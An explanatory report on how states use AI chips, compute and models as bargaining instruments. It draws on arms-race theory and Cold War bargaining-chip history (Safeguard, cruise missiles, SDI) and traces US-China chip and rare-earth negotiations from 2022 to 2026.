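# AI as a bargaining instrument between states, and the dynamics of an AI arms race

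## What it means to bargain with AI, and what an arms race is

Governments now bargain over artificial intelligence (AI) much as they have long done over oil, territory and weapons. They sell or withhold the hardware that AI runs on, allow or block access to the best systems, and sometimes discuss slowing their own development if a rival will do the same. The United States and China are the main parties, and many other countries depend on what one or both of them will supply. A *bargaining instrument* is anything a state can grant, withhold or threaten in order to change what another state does. One kind, the *bargaining chip*, is an asset that a state acquires or keeps mainly to give up in a negotiation.

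AI models learn by processing very large amounts of data on specialised chips, and they also need these chips to run. People in the field call the chips' computing power *compute*. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time, and training one takes large data centres full of these chips. Private companies own most of the chips and models, so a government usually bargains by allowing or refusing their sale or transfer abroad. It does this through *export controls*, rules that forbid such sales and transfers or require a licence for them.

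### What states can bargain with

| Asset | Who holds it | Can the holder take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | American companies design most of the best ones and factories in Taiwan make them; Washington controls their export | Not after delivery, though the seller can stop later shipments |
| Chip-making equipment | A few companies in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, under their governments' export rules | Not the machines themselves, but they need parts and servicing that the maker can stop |
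| Rented compute | Owners of data centres, many of them American cloud companies | Yes, quickly; the customer keeps any model it has already trained |
| Access to models | The companies that develop them | Yes, while the model runs on the developer's own computers; no, once the developer has published its weights, the numbers that store what it learned |
| Restraint in one's own development | Any state able to build frontier models | Yes, at any time, but the state cannot recover the months it gave up |

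How each asset works in a negotiation depends on its entry in the last column. Once a chip has arrived, the seller's leverage comes from the next shipment. A provider of rented compute can threaten to cut it off for as long as the rental lasts, which also gives the customer a reason to look for its own supply. Some assets can change hands without a bargain. Katzke and Futerman (2025) warn in *The Manhattan Trap* that a capable state may steal a model's weights despite strict security, and so close a gap at little cost. A large share of the chips comes from Taiwan, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the island's disputed status already raises fears of a war between the two main bargainers.

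### Arms races, markets and sprints

An *arms race* is a competition in which each side builds up capability mainly in response to the other's build-up. Between 1897 and 1914, German shipbuilding alarmed Britain into building more battleships, which gave Germany a new reason to build. A rough test for an arms race is whether one side would slow down if the other stopped. A company that sells AI to paying customers would carry on if its competitor stopped, and two such companies can both prosper. The test is hard to apply to AI because the same data centre may serve both commercial and national plans, and a government can cite a rival to justify spending that investors wanted anyway.

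A sprint differs from both in having a finish line. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a contest is a race only if it has one. Countries compete over economic output, but there is no "GDP race", because no level of output ends the contest. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a skilled person. For AGI to be a finish line, it would have to give the first country to reach it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could resist it. Without that advantage, the paper argues, losing would be far less terrible. Whether AGI would provide it is disputed. A government that believes it would can defend almost any short-term sacrifice to get there first. If that belief is wrong, the contest and its burdens continue after the sacrifice.

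### The security dilemma

An arms race can start even when no state wants a war. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard explanation, which is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. For example, a country that builds a navy to protect its shipping can also use it to blockade its neighbours. Before the First World War, the British complained that Germany's fleet could only be a weapon against them. Jervis thought they were right about that but overlooked what their own fleet could do to German colonies and trade.

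The severity of the dilemma depends partly on whether offence or defence has the advantage. For Jervis, part of this question is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on offensive forces. If it can spend less, the arms race dies down, because each side can restore its safety with a smaller addition than the one it is answering, until both settle at a stable level. If offence has the advantage, each side must react quickly and strongly, and striking first is an advantage in a crisis.

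The other variable is whether outsiders can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. A fortress cannot march. Where the difference is visible, peaceful states can recognise one another, and an aggressor has to give notice by buying the wrong weapons. Together the variables yield four situations:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: safety calls for the same arms as aggression | A security dilemma, but states can often be safe at the same time |
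| **Postures look different** | No security dilemma, but attack may pay; others get warning | Doubly stable |

AI does poorly on the second variable. Katzke and Futerman consider the military and civilian uses of general-purpose AI nearly indistinguishable. They make an exception for a project to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, because they expect its enormous data centres to reveal it. Experts disagree about the first variable. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that AI will help attackers design biological weapons or find the submarines that carry a rival's nuclear missiles. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts, and others who expect spies to erase any lead. So AI belongs in the top row of the table, but nobody can yet say with confidence in which column.

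AI may lack the stabilising effect that nuclear weapons had through the threat of retaliation. Jervis treated mutual deterrence as equivalent to an advantage for defence, since a state that can still retaliate after an attack has little to gain from striking first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a race to AGI offers no such second strike, because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain. That conclusion depends on the assumption that the race has a finish line that gives the winner this dominance. Even if the assumption is false, states that believe it can still do the same damage. In 1914 Europe's leaders mobilised in the belief that attack had the advantage, when trenches and machine guns in fact favoured defence.

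### Three games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and it reduces such situations to small tables. Suppose states A and B each decide whether to hold back on AI or race. Each state ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and A's ranking comes first in each pair of numbers.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
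| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B holds back and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, though both would have preferred 3. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI arms race this way. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses for safety becomes less secure if its rival continues. The formula has no term for a disaster that would strike both.

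**Stag hunt**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's hunters, who all eat well if they keep to their posts but lose the stag if one of them runs after a rabbit. In this model, each state wants to hold back if the other holds back, and to race if the other races. Katzke and Futerman call it a "trust dilemma" and think it is the right model for superintelligence. A race could start a war, end in loss of control over the AI, or give unchecked power to a few people at home, so even a state that could race alone should prefer that nobody did. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both hold back, 1 each if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. Holding back then has the higher expected payoff if a state thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is above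 one in nine. A government that feared a rival's victory more than a shared disaster would assign different payoffs.

**Chicken**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. The worst result for both comes if neither swerves, so each wants to convince the other that it will not. Two governments that each threaten to cut off supplies the other badly needs may be playing this game, even if their laboratories are playing a different one. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, similarly matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship to chicken, and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt.

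Advice that is sound in one game can be useless or harmful in another. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, proof that the rival is holding back does not help, because a state still does better by racing. Cooperation requires a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing or the prospect of playing again indefinitely, which Jervis thought could make the game resemble a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, verification (the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement) may be nearly enough to secure cooperation. In chicken, a show of resolve can win, unless the rival is equally resolved. Which game the states are playing can also change. In the formal model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), it depends on the size of the lead, the winner's advantage and how harmful losing control would be.

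Officials also shape the game by the options they write down. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum favoured building a line. It covered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but not what would happen if neither did.

### Why rivals miss deals that both would prefer

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when both lose something by fighting. Suppose two states dispute $100. Each can fight for it, at a cost of $20, with an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, if A would win with probability *p*, and fighting costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as fractions of the prize, both prefer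 any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Such deals exist because fighting has a cost. Fearon was writing about war, but his reasoning also applies to other conflicts that hurt both sides, such as one in which the United States withholds chips and China withholds rare earths, metals that many industries need.

Rational governments can still fail to reach the deal, and one of the two main reasons Fearon gives is private information. Each side knows more about its own strength and resolve than the other does, and has a motive to exaggerate them. If both states in the example are certain of victory, each values fighting at $80, so no split of the $100 can satisfy both. Talking does not easily resolve this, because a bluffing state would make the same statements as a strong one.

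The other reason is a *commitment problem*, the inability of a state to promise credibly that it will keep a deal once its power or interests change. It can arise even when both sides know everything. Let A's chance of winning a fight be *p*<sub>1</sub> now and a higher *p*<sub>2</sub> later, and let δ, a number between 0 and 1, stand for the weight that the states give to the future. Fearon shows that B will fight now if

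δ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)²

or, roughly, if B expects to decline a great deal compared with what a fight would cost it. B need not fear that A will attack later. It is enough that A will be able to demand more, and that nothing A promises today can prevent this.

AI makes both problems worse. It is harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues note, and tests of what it can do are imprecise, so two governments may honestly reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead. Inspections would help, but Katzke and Futerman, drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, note that monitoring has to reveal enough to show compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the state under inspection. The speed of AI progress mainly affects commitment. If a rival's power could jump within a year or two, *p*<sub>2</sub> is far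 above *p*<sub>1</sub>, and a promise made at today's balance of power is worth little. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines the extreme case, in which a state that expects to gain a decisive advantage tries to persuade another that it will not abuse that advantage.

Bargaining is also harder when the thing being bargained over is itself a source of power. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and war followed. AI chips similarly strengthen the buyer for the next negotiation. But Fearon adds that this leads to war only if the smallest possible transfer shifts the balance sharply. If that carries over to AI, chips should be easier to bargain over than the weights of a frontier model, because a government can license chips one shipment at a time, while a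 rival either has a copy of the weights or does not.

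## Cold War weapons used as bargaining chips

From 1969 to 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear arms, and American officials repeatedly asked Congress to fund weapons because the negotiators needed something to give up. Declassified records show what these officials told one another in private. The United States traded away most of its Safeguard missile defence but kept most of the cruise missiles that some officials had wanted as leverage. In 1986 President Reagan refused to confine the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) to the laboratory, even in return for the deepest nuclear cuts the two countries had discussed.

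### Safeguard and the ABM Treaty

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tries to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. President Johnson approved a limited one in 1967, partly because he feared that Republicans would accuse him of allowing an "ABM gap", much as Democrats had campaigned on a missile gap in 1960. In March 1969 his successor, Richard Nixon, replaced it with Safeguard, a plan for up to twelve sites. Some would protect America's Minuteman missile silos, and the rest would protect the population against an accident or a small Chinese attack. Jerome Wiesner, a former presidential science adviser, recalled Nixon telling him, "I need the system as a bargaining chip with the Russians".

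Few insiders expected Safeguard to be much more than a bargaining chip. In *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, Spinardi (2010) cites an Army analysis from the Nixon archives which projected that the first two sites would save only 20 of about 1,000 Minuteman missiles from an all-out Soviet attack. Kissinger (1970), in *Contractor Doubts about Safeguard*, told the president that Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, wanted to leave the ABM business. The Senate split 50 to 50 on the programme in August 1969, and the vice-president broke the tie. In *The bargaining chip theory* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1982), a veteran of the negotiations recalled that supporters had repeatedly warned Congress that a vote against the system would undercut the negotiators.

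The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened that November. In April 1970 the Americans offered to limit each side to one site, around its capital. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) suggests that Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, may have expected a refusal, which would have helped them ask Congress for more sites. Moscow showed interest at once, which was awkward because the administration was building sites in North Dakota and Montana and had not requested money for one around Washington. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird worried that the Soviet reply would leak and damage Safeguard in Congress.

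From then on the negotiating position followed the weapons programme. In March 1971 Nixon told his delegation to propose allowing four American sites and one Soviet site, for the sake of "bringing our SALT position in line with our budget requests". The Soviet delegates thought this absurd. In August Kissinger admitted privately that he had "no military rationale" for the sites around the missile fields. He defended them anyway, because the administration had asked Congress for them and he thought they put pressure on Moscow.

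The ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile-defense sites each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one. A separate five-year agreement capped the number of long-range missile launchers on both sides. The one American site, part of the Safeguard system, began full operation in the autumn of 1975, and within days the House of Representatives voted to close it. Safeguard had cost more than $30 billion in 2010 prices.

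Washington did trade its ABM system as a bargaining chip, though Nixon probably had not planned to trade so much of it. In May 1969 Kissinger had advised him that a complete ban on ABM systems was probably against American interests, and Spinardi doubts that a president who wanted only leverage would have pressed for population defence, the part that Congress liked least. Nixon became readier to trade after the Senate fight showed how little support he had. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) from Kissinger's office concede that Congress would not have funded the full system under any circumstances. They also ask Congress for strong support for a new missile submarine and a new bomber, to encourage Moscow to negotiate in the next round.

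### The cruise missile

A cruise missile is a small pilotless jet that carries a nuclear or conventional warhead and flies low enough to slip under radar. American designers revived the idea in the early 1970s, and leverage was part of its appeal. In September 1973, according to a meeting record at the National Security Archive, Deputy Defense Secretary William Clements argued that cruise missiles, larger warheads and better accuracy would put pressure on Moscow without excessive cost. According to CIMSEC's *The Politics of Naval Innovation*, advocates of the Navy's long-range anti-ship version admitted that year that they had no urgent need for it and justified it as a cheap addition to the nuclear version.

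Two years later the Pentagon had found many uses for the cruise missile. The OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, part of the Pentagon's official history, describes Defense Secretary James Schlesinger's plans for limited nuclear strikes from ships, which would need no foreign bases, and for conventional attacks on Soviet naval forces in the Black Sea. "We cannot abandon these types of weapons," he insisted. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Kissinger in August 1975 that his government had hoped to cut military spending but would now have to pay for more air defence and its own cruise missile programme, neither of which it had planned. Dobrynin had a negotiator's reasons to say this, but if he was being candid, the missile was already producing an arms race, although its backers had promoted it as pressure for an agreement.

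The Soviets feared the cruise missile, which should have made it an excellent bargaining chip. Kissinger tried to exchange limits on it for limits on a new Soviet bomber, but the Pentagon preferred to leave cruise missiles for a later treaty. In January 1976 President Ford learned at a meeting that the Pentagon's own proposal offered limits on cruise missiles aboard surface ships, for which the Navy had no programme. Admiral James Holloway explained that the Navy did not think much of them, and the Pentagon had included the limit partly to help kill the idea. Ford replied that they could not have it both ways.

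The SALT II treaty of 1979 counted bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles, and its protocol barred deploying such missiles on land or at sea until the end of 1981. The Senate never approved the treaty. By late 1982 the United States planned to buy more than 8,500 of the missiles.

### Reykjavik and the INF Treaty

In March 1983 Reagan called for a shield against ballistic missiles, which led to a research programme called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Some of his advisers hoped to use it as a bargaining chip, but Reagan wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and saw the shield as insurance that would make abolition safe.

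Ronald Reagan met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Reykjavik in October 1986. The final American offer, recorded in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), would have kept both countries in the ABM Treaty for ten years while they continued the "research, development, and testing permitted by the ABM Treaty" and eliminated their ballistic missiles in two stages. Gorbachev wanted to confine the testing of space weapons to laboratories. Reagan refused, and they left without an agreement.

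The quarrel over laboratories was partly about what the 1972 treaty meant. The treaty banned the development and testing of space-based defences, but Burr describes how Reagan's lawyers had strained to read it as allowing them. So Gorbachev had little idea what "permitted" would cover. This was a commitment problem of the kind Fearon described. The United States had accepted the ban when it had no promising space weapon, and began to reinterpret it when it thought it might get one.

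The two sides were still close to agreement. Notes from a Politburo meeting on 30 October show that Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's formula for SDI research, according to History News Network's *Previously Secret U.S. and Soviet Documents on the 1986 Reagan-Gorbachev Summit* (2006). But the Iran-Contra scandal was about to engulf the White House. American commanders were also resisting the loss of their ballistic missiles, and estimated that replacing them with conventional forces would cost huge sums.

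In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that an agreement on intermediate-range missiles also limit the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). That December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres but did not limit SDI. The United States never deployed the missile defence system that SDI was meant to develop.

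### Why a chip becomes hard to sell

Efforts to make a weapon a stronger bargaining chip can also make its owner less willing to give it up. Suppose that a rival would make concessions worth *r* to be rid of a weapon and puts the chance that its owner will build it at *q*. The rival will offer at most *q* × *r*. The owner will accept only if the offer exceeds *v*, the value of keeping the weapon, which includes avoiding the political trouble of overruling its backers. If *r* is 10 and *q* is 0.2, the rival will offer at most 2, which is enough if *v* is 1. To get a better offer, the owner can fund the programme generously and praise it in public. If that raises *q* to 0.9, the rival will offer up to 9. But the same money and praise may also raise *v* to 12, and then the owner will refuse.

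Hayes (1974), in *Equality + Bargaining Chips = Arms Race*, described how *v* rises. An intelligent opponent will not make concessions in return for a bluff, so the programme has to keep moving forward. As it does, more money is spent, more stages are completed, more people's careers depend on it, and the public arguments for it win sincere converts. The opponent starts chips of its own because it does not want to give up something real for a mere chip. If both sides also insist on ending up equal, Hayes argued, the negotiators spend their time cancelling each other's chips, and any weapon they leave out of the deal adds to the total stock of weapons.

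His main example was the MIRV, a missile with several warheads that can each hit a different target. In his account, the programme's momentum led the United States to begin testing during the first SALT talks, after which Moscow would not accept a ban. Kissinger's office blamed the Soviet side, which wanted to restrict production and deployment but would not admit the inspectors needed to verify those limits. Both explanations may be right. The United States was ahead, so a ban on tests would have stopped the Soviet Union from catching up.

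Safeguard is a useful check on this theory because it was a large programme that collapsed after years of investment. Spinardi presents it as evidence against the belief that weapons acquire unstoppable momentum. The Army preferred a different design, the contractor wanted to leave, and no contract or international obligation prevented cancellation. In terms of the arithmetic, *v* stayed low, but *q* was also falling. A State Department paper of January 1970 warned that if Congress rejected the second phase, Moscow's incentive to negotiate might almost vanish. A government can trade away a bargaining chip of this kind only while its opponent overestimates domestic support for it.

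### Did the chips bring Moscow to the table?

Supporters of these programmes answer that without them the Soviet Union would have had no reason to negotiate. Safeguard's history partly supports this. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected an American plea to limit defences, and by 1970 his government wanted to limit them. But the Soviet Union had other reasons to change its mind. CIA analysts reported in August 1970 that it had cut back its plans for defending Moscow, probably because it recognised that enough incoming missiles would overwhelm the system. In December, as *Nixon and Arms Control* notes, it formally proposed an agreement on ABM systems alone, which would have left it free to modernise its offensive missiles.

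Safeguard more plausibly secured the link between talks on missile defenses and talks on offensive missiles. In May 1971 the Soviet side agreed to negotiate on both at the same time, which led to the caps on launchers. The value of those caps is unclear. Hayes thought that Moscow already preferred testing a new generation of missiles to building more of the old ones, and according to Kissinger's briefing notes, it may not have planned to exceed its existing number of land-based missiles.

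The evidence on SDI's value as a bargaining chip is mixed. Its first chief scientist, Gerold Yonas, says in the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that he believes it played some role in ending the Cold War, and Gorbachev's persistence at Reykjavik shows how seriously he took it. But nine months before Reykjavik, Gorbachev had already proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000, and in 1987 he signed a treaty without getting any limit on SDI in return. At Reykjavik, SDI blocked a larger agreement. It may also have made that agreement conceivable in the first place, but the records cannot settle this.

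The best evidence that bargaining chips can work comes from the INF Treaty, which dealt with other weapons. In 1979 NATO announced that it would station American Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe while offering talks on limits. In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if Moscow scrapped its comparable missiles. Soviet negotiators walked out when the first American missiles arrived in 1983, returned to arms talks in 1985, and accepted a similar bargain in 1987. A veteran had written in The Christian Science Monitor in 1982 that the United States had gone on to deploy every SALT-era chip except the ABM, and the INF Treaty added a second exception. The missiles were an unlikely exception, since they were real weapons with strong backers. It may have helped that NATO had tied them to negotiations from the start, and that the Pentagon could keep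 its cruise missiles at sea and on bombers. During the signing summit, the Los Angeles Times' *The Threat Lurking in the Weeds* reported that some strategists already feared cruise missiles would replace the intercontinental missiles, which the two countries hoped to agree to cut by half the following spring.

### How AI differs

Safeguard's only customer was the US government, and Congress could end the project with a vote. Spinardi, drawing on the scholar William Walker, contrasts such projects with commercial technologies, which customers and further investment entrench whether or not politicians stay committed. AI is mostly a commercial technology. The companies that own the chips and models had investors, users and lobbyists before diplomats considered trading them, so *v* is high at the outset. A government can refuse an export licence, but to offer a halt in development it would have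 to restrain firms that have their own reasons to continue.

Civilian use makes AI even harder to bargain away. Cruise missiles posed a smaller version of this problem, because a range limit would have restricted conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, and the Pentagon had come to value the conventional ones. A limit on general-purpose AI would also affect hospitals, banks and software companies.

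Arms control also relied on counting things visible from satellites, such as silos, submarines and large radars. Averell Harriman, a former ambassador to Moscow, warned in a passage quoted by the U.S. Naval Institute (1982) that cruise missiles were too small to count and would make future agreements impossible. Negotiators found ways round some of these problems. Since satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried, the Americans proposed to treat every missile of a type that had been tested with MIRVs as if it carried them. Inspectors might count large data centres or chips in a similar way, but the count would not measure how capable the models were, and better software can get more out of the same chips.

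A state also cannot give up what it has learned. The engineers who built the INF missiles still knew how to make them after the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed them. But rebuilding a missile force takes factories and years, while anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough chips can have the model running again within hours. The opportunity to trade a weapon away can also close early. A ban on testing MIRVs would have been fairly easy to verify before the United States first tested them in 1968, but the SALT talks did not begin until 1969.

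## American AI chips and Chinese rare earths, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the United States began to block sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. American officials treated these controls as a matter of national security and would not trade them for concessions. Washington began to bargain over them in 2025, after China restricted exports of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets for cars, jet engines and missiles. By the end of that year President Trump had approved the sale to China of a chip several times as powerful as the best one Nvidia could sell there in January. The Chinese government then blocked most imports of the chip.

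### How the two became linked

The first Trump administration had worked with the Netherlands and Japan to keep chip-making equipment from China, and President Biden extended the policy to chips. The original aim was to deny advanced AI to the Chinese armed forces, but because China deliberately shares technology between civilian and military research, the controls had to cover both. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* recounts how the justification for the controls gradually widened to include winning an AI race, and how allies began to wonder whether Washington was protecting their security or its own companies.

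Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, responded by designing weaker chips for China that stayed within the limits, including the H20. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence too. The company forecast that this would cut its revenue by $15 billion, GDN Online reported.

Five days earlier, China had imposed its own licensing rule on exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them, in retaliation for Trump's new tariffs. Licensing suits retaliation because the commerce ministry can restrict a customer's supply without a ban, by delaying the permission each exporter needs. China had used rare earths against Japan in 2010, yet Just Security's contributors thought the United States looked unprepared.

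Negotiators met in Geneva in May and agreed to lower tariffs and ease the rare-earth controls. Within days, the US Commerce Department warned that using AI chips from Huawei, China's leading maker, "anywhere in the world" broke American export rules, and Beijing complained that the warning violated the agreement. It is unclear whether the American trade negotiators knew the warning was coming. The Americans accused China of holding back the licences it had promised.

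Over the next few weeks, Washington sought leverage by restricting exports to China of chip-design software, jet-engine parts, nuclear materials and ethane (a gas used to make plastics), and by starting to revoke Chinese students' visas. None of these steps seemed intended to last, according to *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks*, a Bloomberg report in TTNews. The Commerce Department told one software company that its products posed an unacceptable risk of military use in China. It told ethane producers something similar while their tankers sat idle in port, although ethane has little to do with weapons and is easy to buy elsewhere.

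These curbs were bargaining chips in the strict sense. The Army spent years and billions of dollars on Safeguard before Nixon could trade it away, while the Commerce Department imposed these curbs with only a few letters. But they were weak chips because American exporters lost sales. China could expect Washington to lift the ethane curb eventually, even without a concession, because American companies wanted to sell ethane.

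### London and the magnets

The two sides met again in London on 9 and 10 June 2025. KRDO reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had described the situation to CNBC as "mutual-assured annoyance". He said China had been slow to release its magnets, so the United States had taken countermeasures. This resembled a game of chicken, since each government was hurting its own companies to outlast the other.

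In a limited exchange, China agreed to resume regular exports of rare earths to American manufacturers, and the United States agreed to withdraw curbs it had imposed the previous month. Kurtenbach and Weissert (2025) reported at the end of June that the two governments had signed an agreement. According to Chinese customs figures, exports of rare earth magnets to the United States rose from about 46 tonnes in May to 353 tonnes in June.

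According to Stratfor's *U.S., China* (2025), the Chinese delegation in London made no commitment on the rare earths used in American fighter jets and missiles, and appeared to link them to relief from the controls on advanced chips. Firstpost described one of these metals, samarium, as critical to American weapons. China therefore seems to have raised chips at the talks, even though Bloomberg reported that the ban on Nvidia's best products was not up for negotiation.

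### Was the H20 part of the deal?

The same week, a Senate subcommittee questioned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the chief American negotiator. "There is no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths," he replied, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China's Critical Minerals* (2025). He cited the curb on the H20 as proof that the administration was not relaxing its chip controls.

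In mid-July Nvidia announced that it would resume selling the H20 to China and that the US government had promised it licences. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," Lutnick told Reuters. According to Wccftech, he said on CNBC that the administration had held up the chip and then, in the magnets deal, told the Chinese that sales would resume. A month earlier, Bessent had cited the H20 curb to the Senate as evidence that chips were not for trade. He now called it "a negotiating chip" that the Americans had used in Geneva and London, according to a letter of protest to Lutnick from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025).

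Pekingnology's *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* reports a third account, from China's commerce ministry. The ministry said the United States had already lifted its restrictions under the London agreement in early July, and had then allowed H20 sales on its own initiative.

These accounts are hard to reconcile, and each speaker had a motive. Bessent was answering a Democratic senator who suspected him of trading away national security. By July, Lutnick had to explain why the administration had reversed itself, and an exchange for magnets sounded better than a request from Nvidia. The Chinese ministry also had reason to deny a trade, since admitting that China had received something could invite demands for concessions in return. The timing also fits poorly with Lutnick's version, because magnet shipments had recovered in June, before anyone announced the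 H20's return. This order of events could be explained by a private promise in London, or by a decision that the White House made afterwards and then presented as part of the deal.

Whichever account is true, the disagreement matters because there is no agreed obligation to enforce if one party describes an exchange and the other describes a gift. Washington could hardly accuse Beijing of breaking a bargain over the H20 when Beijing denied having made one.

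In August the administration also required Nvidia and its American competitor AMD to pay the government 15% of their revenue from the sales in return for licences. As Just Security notes, the US Constitution bans taxes on exports, and the law behind the export controls forbids the government to charge for processing a licence. Fortune (2025) quoted the economist Derek Scissors, who argued that if the government charged only when it relaxed an export control, it would be risking security for revenue, "effectively the same as cutting the defense budget". The payments would also make the controls harder to tighten, because the Treasury would lose revenue.

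### The October escalation and the Busan truce

The truce broke down again in the autumn. On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their subsidiaries. Officials had drafted a version before London and argued about when to issue it without upsetting the talks. China answered on 9 October with much wider controls on more rare earths, industrial diamonds and lithium-battery technology. It also claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, as the United States had long done for foreign-made goods under its own chip rules. The next day Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all Chinese imports from 1 November.

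After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, China suspended its October controls for a year and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule. China's April licensing system stayed in place, so Beijing could still slow shipments. In September 2026 Bessent announced a two-month extension, to 10 January 2027, and in November AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported the matching Chinese announcement. Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) reported that China also continued to suspend some tariffs, special port fees and measures against a number of American companies, and that Washington continued to suspend its measures against Chinese shipping.

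The truce also included Chinese purchases of American crops. Bessent said in September 2026 that China was keeping its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm products, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Soybean purchases are much easier to verify than most of what the two governments argue about, because both sides can count the shipments.

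### The H200

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, in return for a 25% share for the US government. An H200 is six to seven times as powerful as an H20, by the measure of processing power that American export rules use. It belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, one behind the Blackwell chips that stayed off limits.

Accounts differ again on why he did it. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says Washington and Beijing negotiated the arrangement, but also mentions months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) credits Huang and Trump with brokering it. If the lobbying was decisive, the H200 was a concession to an American company that also benefited China, and the United States may have got nothing from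 Beijing in return.

A rule in January 2026 put the decision into effect. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, had started from a presumption of refusal. Now it would consider each application on its merits if the applicant met extra security requirements. The government also changed how it collected its share. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips had to enter the United States, where a 25% tariff applied, before they could go on to China. A tariff on imports avoids, at least in form, the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

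In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) released details of Nvidia's and AMD's licence applications to sell more than 3.4 million chips to companies with Chinese ties. By 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 of the chips, about a quarter, across 21 applications. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) lists some of the buyers: Tencent and its subsidiaries (150,000 chips), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000). The Pentagon has identified all four as having ties to the Chinese military.

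Very few of the chips reached mainland China. The country's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, required companies to get its approval for each purchase, and for months it approved almost none. The first sizable deliveries came in the summer, when ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent received about 10,000 chips each, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Regulators wanted companies to keep most of the chips they were allowed to buy in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run so many. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting there by November.

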